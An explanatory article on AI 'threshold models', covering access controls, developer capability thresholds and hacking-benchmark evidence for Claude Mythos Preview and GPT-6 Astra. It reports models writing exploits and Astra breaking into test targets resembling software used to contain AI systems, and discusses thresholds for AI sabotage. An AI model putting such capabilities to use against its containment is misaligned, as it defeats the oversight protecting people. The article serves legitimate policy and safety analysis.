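# Threshold models: when an AI system's capabilities make access a central design decision

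## What is a threshold model?

A threshold model is an AI model whose capabilities make the terms of access matter as much as the model itself. The clearest example is from June 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic began selling one large language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was generally available, meaning any paying customer could use it without individual vetting. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. Both had the same price and the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. They differed in their safeguards (measures that lower the chance of harm from a model) and in who could use them.

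For most work, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ little. Anthropic reported that the new safeguards did not activate in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. But on tests of hacking skills, such as writing programs that exploit a software flaw, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of the company's less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the pair. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards redirect those requests to Opus 4.8. A customer who moves from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 therefore gets a much stronger hacking tool without any retraining of the underlying model.

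"Threshold model" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Anthropic used similar language at the launch, writing that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Mythos-class is its name for the tier that began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The term "capability threshold" is narrower and means a level of ability, stated in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A model can be a threshold model without crossing any stated capability threshold if its developer never set one for the ability that turned out to matter.

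### The four parts of an access model

An access model is the set of rules and technical controls that determine who can use an AI model, which capabilities they can use and for which tasks, what the developer can observe of their use, and how the developer can revoke access.

Admission can range from anyone with a credit card to a hand-picked list of users. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. Anthropic said it would add partners in consultation with the US government and later let cybersecurity organisations apply. This is a form of trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users abilities that it blocks for everyone else.

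A developer can decide separately, subject by subject, which abilities a user gets. Besides the version for network defenders, Anthropic planned one for biologists that would remove the safeguards on biology and chemistry but keep those on hacking, so a laboratory approved for help with gene therapy would get no extra help breaking into computers. The company can also let people use a model through a product instead of querying it directly. In September 2026 it repeated the June arrangement with two successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which again have identical weights. Only vetted users may query Mythos 5.1 directly. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new pair also covers Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every customer on the company's enterprise plan can use it.

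Customers who use Mythos-class models must accept that Anthropic keeps all their traffic for 30 days, even if they reach the models through another company's platform. Anthropic says it does this to catch attacks spread over many requests, each of which may look harmless on its own, and to catch new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. It says it will not train new models on this data.

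A developer can withdraw access from one account or from everybody, or withdraw a single ability. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on servers the developer controls, and users send requests to it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run.

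*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a tool and information, since it is a file that people can inspect, copy and share. Hosting lets a developer offer use of the tool while keeping the file. The paper divides the resulting controls into use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop a user from altering or rebuilding it to escape the use controls. Use controls achieve little without modification and reproduction controls, because someone with their own copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

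A developer who publishes weights can still decide what to train into the model and can try to choose who gets the first copies, but has little other control. The developer cannot see what users ask, block a particular request, or recall the file. Even limiting who gets the first copies tends to fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Shevlane surveyed technical remedies for models that run on users' own machines, including encrypted weights that need a secret key and networks built to fail if anyone retrains them, but still judged the effort very difficult.

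OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT, gave an example in a comment to a US government agency. It and Microsoft had found state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it had a commercial reason to make this argument, but the argument is correct regardless.

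Hosting a model lets the developer control access to it, but not completely. Solaiman noted that users can share passwords or screens with people the developer never admitted. Users can also train a new model on the hosted model's answers, and Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries as one defence.

### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Terms of access matter most where an ability is dual use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm, often through the same request. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be a programmer who plans to fix the flaws or someone who wants to exploit them. It is impossible to tell which from the wording, but knowing who is asking may settle it. This is the main argument for vetting users as well as filtering requests.

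Withholding part of a dual-use tool rarely separates the good uses from the bad ones. Shevlane illustrated this with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried that its replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the chatbot's full capabilities.

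Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other sources. A model that explains how a famous computer virus worked provides no uplift if an encyclopaedia explains it equally well. A model that finds a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and writes a working exploit provides something no search engine offers. Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model. The exploit may enable a novice to carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't, while it may only save a skilled team some weeks.

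Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. OpenAI used the idea when it reported a test of whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats, and concluded that the model posed "no significant marginal risk". A weakness of this measure is that ten successive releases can each add little risk over the one before but together add a great deal, which a developer who looks only at the latest release may miss.

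### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide how widely to release GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, listed misuses that worried the company, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

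The larger versions followed in a staged release, in which a family of models is published gradually to allow time to study the effects of each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence: 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the first release. Meanwhile, four outside research institutions studied the model, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface.

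The findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The gain between the last two was so small that OpenAI counted it as a reason to publish, which is marginal-risk reasoning, though OpenAI didn't call it that. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

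OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found discussion of GPT-2 but no sign of working tools. The people discussing it showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The team attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, so the warning itself may have drawn some of the interest. They also acknowledged that this kind of monitoring would not have detected governments or skilled criminals. By then, secrecy was becoming less useful anyway, because students had independently replicated GPT-2 and one group had published a similar model.

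Critics objected more to how OpenAI presented its caution than to the caution itself. In February 2019, the digital-rights group EFF warned that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing up the claim. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but wondered whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to produce them.

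In June 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights. It opened the service as a private beta for approved customers, reviewed each application before it could go live, and promised to cut off uses such as harassment and spam (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked how open-ended an application was, because a program that generates unlimited text on any subject is easier to abuse than one with a narrow task. OpenAI said it hosted the model partly to limit misuse, but also to bring in revenue and because its models were too large for most people to run. A developer's choice to host a model is therefore weak evidence that the developer thinks it is dangerous.

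Two years later, Shevlane named the practice structured access. He used the term for a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents harmful use and stops the user from modifying or rebuilding the system to get around the limits. GPT-3 was his early example. He called the release of GPT-2 selective disclosure instead, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at dangerous tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely.

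He also addressed the complaint that structured access leaves power with the companies. He answered that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Giving people a shared say would require governments or independent bodies to set the terms, and he wanted structured access to operate within such a framework.

Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and was by then at the AI company Hugging Face, described release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More openness makes a system easier for outsiders to study and audit but causes developers to lose control of the risks, while less openness concentrates power in a few rich companies. She found that from 2018 to 2022 the more powerful language models, especially those from large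 companies, tended to be closed.

The scale's six levels barely distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because customers reach both through Anthropic's hosted services. The two differ in the abilities each product blocks and in what Solaiman called gating, a choice about whom to admit that developers make in addition to the technical choice about access.

### Measured abilities and the test of access

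In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compared the GPT-2 decision with Anthropic's refusal to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had acted on general precaution, without knowing what text on demand would do to the world. Anthropic's decision, he wrote, was "not about an amorphous fear", since the company had demonstrated specific software flaws that the model had found. He was taking Anthropic's word for much of this, and found it credible partly because large technology and security firms had joined the effort.

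The main change since 2019 is in measurement. OpenAI could rate how convincing GPT-2's prose was, but nobody knew how to convert a credibility score into an amount of harm. Testing whether a model can write a working exploit is much closer to measuring the harm people fear. The test is still not a real attack, and the developer usually runs it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also had the UK government's AI Security Institute test the model's hacking ability.

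The contrast suggests a working definition of a threshold model as one for which changing only the access terms would greatly change the expected harm or benefit. GPT-2 doesn't meet this definition, at least in hindsight, because OpenAI expanded access from a few partners to everyone with very little visible effect. Mythos 5 very probably does, because offering it to every customer with the hacking safeguards off would give attackers the same tool as defenders.

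Benefits count in the same way. Anthropic says its protein designers did parts of their drug-design work about ten times faster with Mythos 5. Fable 5 customers could not get that help at launch because most requests about biology went to Opus 4.8. If the company's figure is even roughly right, a cautious setting slows medical research, and that loss should be weighed against the attacks the setting prevents.

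"Greatly" has no numerical cutoff, and people will disagree about borderline cases. Whether a model counts as a threshold model can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2019 OpenAI justified its second release partly by arguing that many others could already train a system of similar ability. Once an open-weight model can do what Mythos 5 does, restrictions on Mythos 5 will protect very little.

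## How do developers decide where the threshold lies?

Developers set a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm severe enough to plan for. They describe how someone would cause it and identify the step that stops most people today. The threshold is the ability that would get someone past that step, and the developer then decides which safeguards a model with that ability needs. Google DeepMind, for example, studies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to follow one of them.

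That definition appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research.

### From a harm to an ability

Hacking illustrates how developers derive a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A ransomware attack that closes one hospital for a week falls far below this level of harm, and OpenAI deals with harms of that size under its other rules.

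Developers next describe how the harm could come about. Criminals and governments already break into computer networks, but an ambitious operation needs people who can find a usable flaw, write an exploit for it and move through the network unnoticed. Such people are scarce, which limits how many operations anyone can run at once. OpenAI worries that a model could remove this limit and multiply the kinds of attack that already happen. If a shortage of skilled labour is the main obstacle, developers set the threshold at the point where a model can automate that labour.

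Safeguards have to match the way harm could occur. OpenAI plans for both malicious users and models that cause harm on their own. For malicious users, it can argue that its safeguards stop them from getting dangerous help from the model, or that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large. It can also argue that the people with access won't misuse the model, an approach it calls trust-based access. Vetting therefore counts as a safeguard, and a developer that vets users well can leave more of a model's abilities enabled.

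Developers set thresholds for only some dangerous abilities. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because the risk didn't fit these criteria. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. A missing threshold may mean only that the developer can't measure the ability.

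Because the "net new" test uses a fixed date, it counts the small increases in marginal risk that build up over successive releases. The threshold for novel biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Compute, capability, risk and outcome

A developer could also base the threshold on something other than a capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares four options.

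A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, and many large models are harmless, so the Forum recommends using compute as a first filter at most. A compute threshold would also treat Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 alike, because they share their training.

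A risk threshold limits how likely and how large a harm may be. For example, aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such records, and their systems may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and it is easier to measure than risk. But capability thresholds don't account for who will use the model or in what circumstances.

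An outcome threshold starts from a list of intolerable results and scenarios that lead to them. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario. Conveniently, the scenarios can stay the same while models change. But read literally, "uniquely" would exclude a model that only matches a dangerous rival, however much harm it could do.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check reliably.

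### Why thresholds describe abilities

An invented example shows how hard it is to check a limit on risk. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups attempt a major cyberattack each year, that 0.1% of them succeed, and that each success does $1 billion of harm. A new model then raises the success rate to 0.3%. Average successes go from one a year to three, and the added expected harm is:

1,000 × (0.003 − 0.001) × $1 billion = $2 billion a year

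Everything here depends on the 0.3%, which is a guess about the model's uplift. Other guesses give very different answers:

| Success rate with the model | Extra successes a year | Added expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 0.1 | $0.1 billion |
| 0.15% | 0.5 | $0.5 billion |
| 0.3% | 2 | $2 billion |
| 1% | 9 | $9 billion |

A company that had promised to add no more than $1 billion of expected harm a year would release the model if it used either of the two lower guesses and withhold it if it used either of the two higher ones. The other inputs are no more certain. For example, a model that makes attacks easier may attract new attackers. If attempts double to 2,000 and the success rate is 0.3%, successes rise from one a year to six, and the added harm is $5 billion.

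An experiment could in principle replace the guess, but no developer can run one of the size required. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 0.1% success rate from a 0.3% one would take nearly 8,000 would-be attackers with access to the model and as many without it.

The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Raising the yearly chance of a single $200 billion attack by one percentage point adds $2 billion to the expected yearly harm, the same as two more $1 billion attacks a year. Only the $200 billion attack would be severe by OpenAI's definition. This is one reason for a risk threshold to include both the likelihood and the size of a harm.

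Developers write thresholds as abilities because it is much easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm it would cause. For example, a team can ask a model to write a working exploit for a well-defended web browser and look at the result. But the developer still guesses about harm, perhaps without any arithmetic, when it chooses that ability as the threshold instead of a weaker or stronger one.

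Google DeepMind discloses more of its estimate. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR excerpted in December 2025, has three sets of Critical Capability Levels, covering misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A model that reaches a level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards.

A model reaches Google's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources and that help results in additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The level describes an ability, but applying it requires estimating risk, which involves the kind of guess in the table above.

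### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two levels for hacking. The wording it applied in September 2026 dates from April 2025.

A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences) or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws useful in a real attack).

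OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if, with no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write exploits that work against them. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI reserves this level for dangers "with no ready precedent", whereas a High model makes existing dangers significantly worse.

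For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. These requirements don't oblige OpenAI to keep a High model from the public. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

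Developers don't decide by test scores alone. OpenAI sets some scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions.

Where the threshold lies depends heavily on how developers interpret words such as "reasonably" and "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticised the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the definition, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model GPT-6 Astra had met it.

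The commentary also objected to the word "automating", because AI could make human hackers far more effective long before it replaced them. This seems right. A model that made every skilled hacker five times faster would ease the shortage of skilled labour about as much as one that did some of the work alone, so both models should count if that shortage is what limits attacks.

### Anthropic's move towards risk reports

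Anthropic also began with fixed levels. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability threshold to a required set of safeguards, graded as AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, ended that arrangement. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

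Thresholds remain in the policy. Version 3.4, of July 2026, has four:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to stand in for the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones;
- enough access and independence for an AI system to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- the automation or dramatic acceleration of research, for now chiefly AI research.

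For known weapons, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards as a minimum. But its thresholds no longer come with a complete list of what would make a model safe enough. Anthropic says nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which measures will suffice. It recommends that a developer instead make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

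The arguments go into Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. They cover all its public models and some internal ones. For each danger, Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing directors, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive.

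This describes risk better, because a model's danger depends on its safeguards and users as well as its abilities. It is also harder to enforce. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had put a required safeguard in place, but reasonable people will disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

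None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's main policy on catastrophic risk is about hacking, the ability that did most to make Mythos-class models threshold models. METR had listed hacking among the subjects of the version of the policy in force in late 2025.

The choice of harm may explain this. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Few cyberattacks would meet that definition, while OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is easier to reach. Two developers who start from different harms could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

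Anthropic restricted its models even though it had no threshold for doing so. As a result, people outside the company could not have looked up how much hacking ability would lead to restrictions, and there is still no way to look up what would end them.

### Precautionary designation

When a developer cannot rule out that a model is over a threshold, it can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it were over. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High for hacking. The company applied the safeguards for that level without claiming proof that the model had reached it.

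Scores on cybersecurity tests had been climbing fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports scores from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into practice systems to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High threshold. It released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later.

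Precaution makes sense partly because a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to write a working exploit may be unable to, or the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Wrongly treating a model as safe can also do more lasting harm than wrongly treating it as High. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, security researchers will meet needless refusals until it corrects the error. If it wrongly treats the model as safe, attackers may get the ability before any safeguards are in place, and OpenAI can't undo attacks that have already happened. But a company could use this argument to justify almost any restriction. A precautionary label is also less informative, because customers who see "High" can't tell whether the model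 has the abilities in the definition or OpenAI merely failed to exclude them.

OpenAI took the same step one level up on 7 August 2026, when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It kept testing the model but paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Twenty-five days later, it firmly concluded that Astra was Critical. The precaution covered the weeks in which OpenAI was gathering evidence, which is probably the best use of such a precaution.

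Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis its policy at the time would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

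*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors, in a filing of 10 November, that it met the current version of its research threshold. The company based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The threshold covers AI progress that Anthropic observes or expects to run at twice its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would have to be about 81-fold.

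A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment covers a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading. The declaration is a warning about future models and gives customers no new reason to think that the model they can use today is dangerous.

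### Can developers move their own thresholds?

Developers write the thresholds, judge when a model has crossed one, and can revise them. A good deal of evidence supports the obvious objection that such rules bind nobody.

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Its own conditions require it to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

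The Critical level was the first serious test of OpenAI's framework. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

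The 2025 rule called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether the controls it announced in August count as the safeguards the rule required, and OpenAI also judged that. Outsiders can't be sure who makes these judgments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

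Anthropic has also changed its thresholds at awkward moments. It revised the one for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, the month before it launched Mythos 5. It said the new wording would better track the danger it intended, which may well be true. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers that change and one to the research threshold. Such disclosure helps, but the people who rewrite a threshold may already know how an unreleased model performs, and readers of the new text usually don't.

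Developers reply that fixed thresholds would be worse, because companies couldn't correct mistakes in them. They wrote the early thresholds with little evidence, and some were unclear. For example, readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy couldn't tell whether doubled progress meant faster gains in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities.

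Anthropic also argues that thresholds with burdensome consequences discourage honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out the reasoning. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare one. The November declaration fits this account, since it came after Anthropic had loosened the link between thresholds and fixed safeguards. It fits the critics' account equally well, because by then declaring that it had met the threshold committed Anthropic to less.

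Anthropic also replies that if one company pauses while less careful ones continue, those companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose influence. This is a reasonable worry about a unilateral pause, but a weaker argument for letting each company decide alone when its rivals' conduct excuses it from pausing. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". Its policy still commits it to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model over the research threshold and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

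Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the trust, and the company promises to publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. About once a year, it pays an outside party to review whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

With these checks, a self-written threshold is closer to a public statement of intent than to a law. It is still worth having because anyone can compare what OpenAI did in August 2026 with what it wrote in April 2025. No such comparison was possible when the company withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

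Governments have started to turn parts of these statements into duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish, and comply with, a safety framework covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit both sets of rules. The framework's tiers cover harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that the company had stopped tracking a year earlier.

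Outside rules can therefore affect which dangers a developer has to consider, but they have done less to set the threshold itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable, yet both the Californian law and the European code leave developers to define their own thresholds.

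## What evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, mainly because of how well they did in hacking tests. Some of those tests are puzzles with known solutions. In others, the model attacks current software and looks for flaws that nobody has reported. Puzzle scores are easy to compare across models, but they are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the model.

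An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit that turns the flaw into something useful, such as running commands on someone else's computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats these two skills separately in its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. Much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arises because people have different skills in mind.

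### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported three main test results in the system card for Mythos Preview. The first was on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic gave the model ten tries at each of 35 challenges, and it succeeded every time. A perfect score can't show how far the model is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, because Cybench has no harder challenges to separate them. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models.

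CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real open-source software. The model gets a general description of the flaw and has to trigger it. With one try per task, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which reduces the gap from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the intended flaw, and it suspects that the best models have effectively reached the benchmark's ceiling.

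The third test measured how well models could write exploits for version 147 of the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had already found crashes in that version, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had fixed the underlying flaws in the next one. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five tries per category to build a working exploit. A model got full marks for running code of its own choosing and half marks for partial control.

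In earlier work, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably. However, nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from, so the 250 trials provide less evidence than 250 independent ones would. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably.

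Removing the two easiest flaws raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had identified those flaws as promising and spent its effort on exploits it couldn't finish. The choice of tasks can therefore change a model's score in ways testers don't expect.

The Firefox test was also easier than a real attack because Anthropic ran the browser's JavaScript engine, which executes the code in web pages, without the sandbox that normally isolates that code from the rest of the computer. Success in the test alone would not have let an attacker take over a user's machine. For evidence of more realistic attacks, Anthropic relies on its own research on real software, in which it says Mythos Preview found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and wrote exploits for many of them with little human help.

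### GPT-6 Astra

Before testing Astra, OpenAI had retired two of the tests it once used to decide whether a model was High, because models had reached the tests' ceilings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replacements. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

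The scoring was generous. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any of them ended with the model running code of its choice. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in five with a probability of:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Allowing a model several attempts is a fair way to measure danger, since attackers can also try again. But the result isn't comparable with one from a benchmark that allows a single attempt.

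OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that a model has seen the answers, or something close to them, in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its code. This skill is useful to an attacker, but the benchmark wasn't supposed to measure it.

OpenAI built a new test set from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra got its own code to run far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. Each flaw counts for five percentage points, so small differences on this set mean little. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which is stronger evidence because there were no published accounts of those flaws for it to memorise.

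Another internal test had 22 targets that resembled software OpenAI uses to contain its own AI systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the targets, and Sol broke into one.

OpenAI's most direct evidence comes from expert assessments in which staff had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both strongly defended. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends.

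Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

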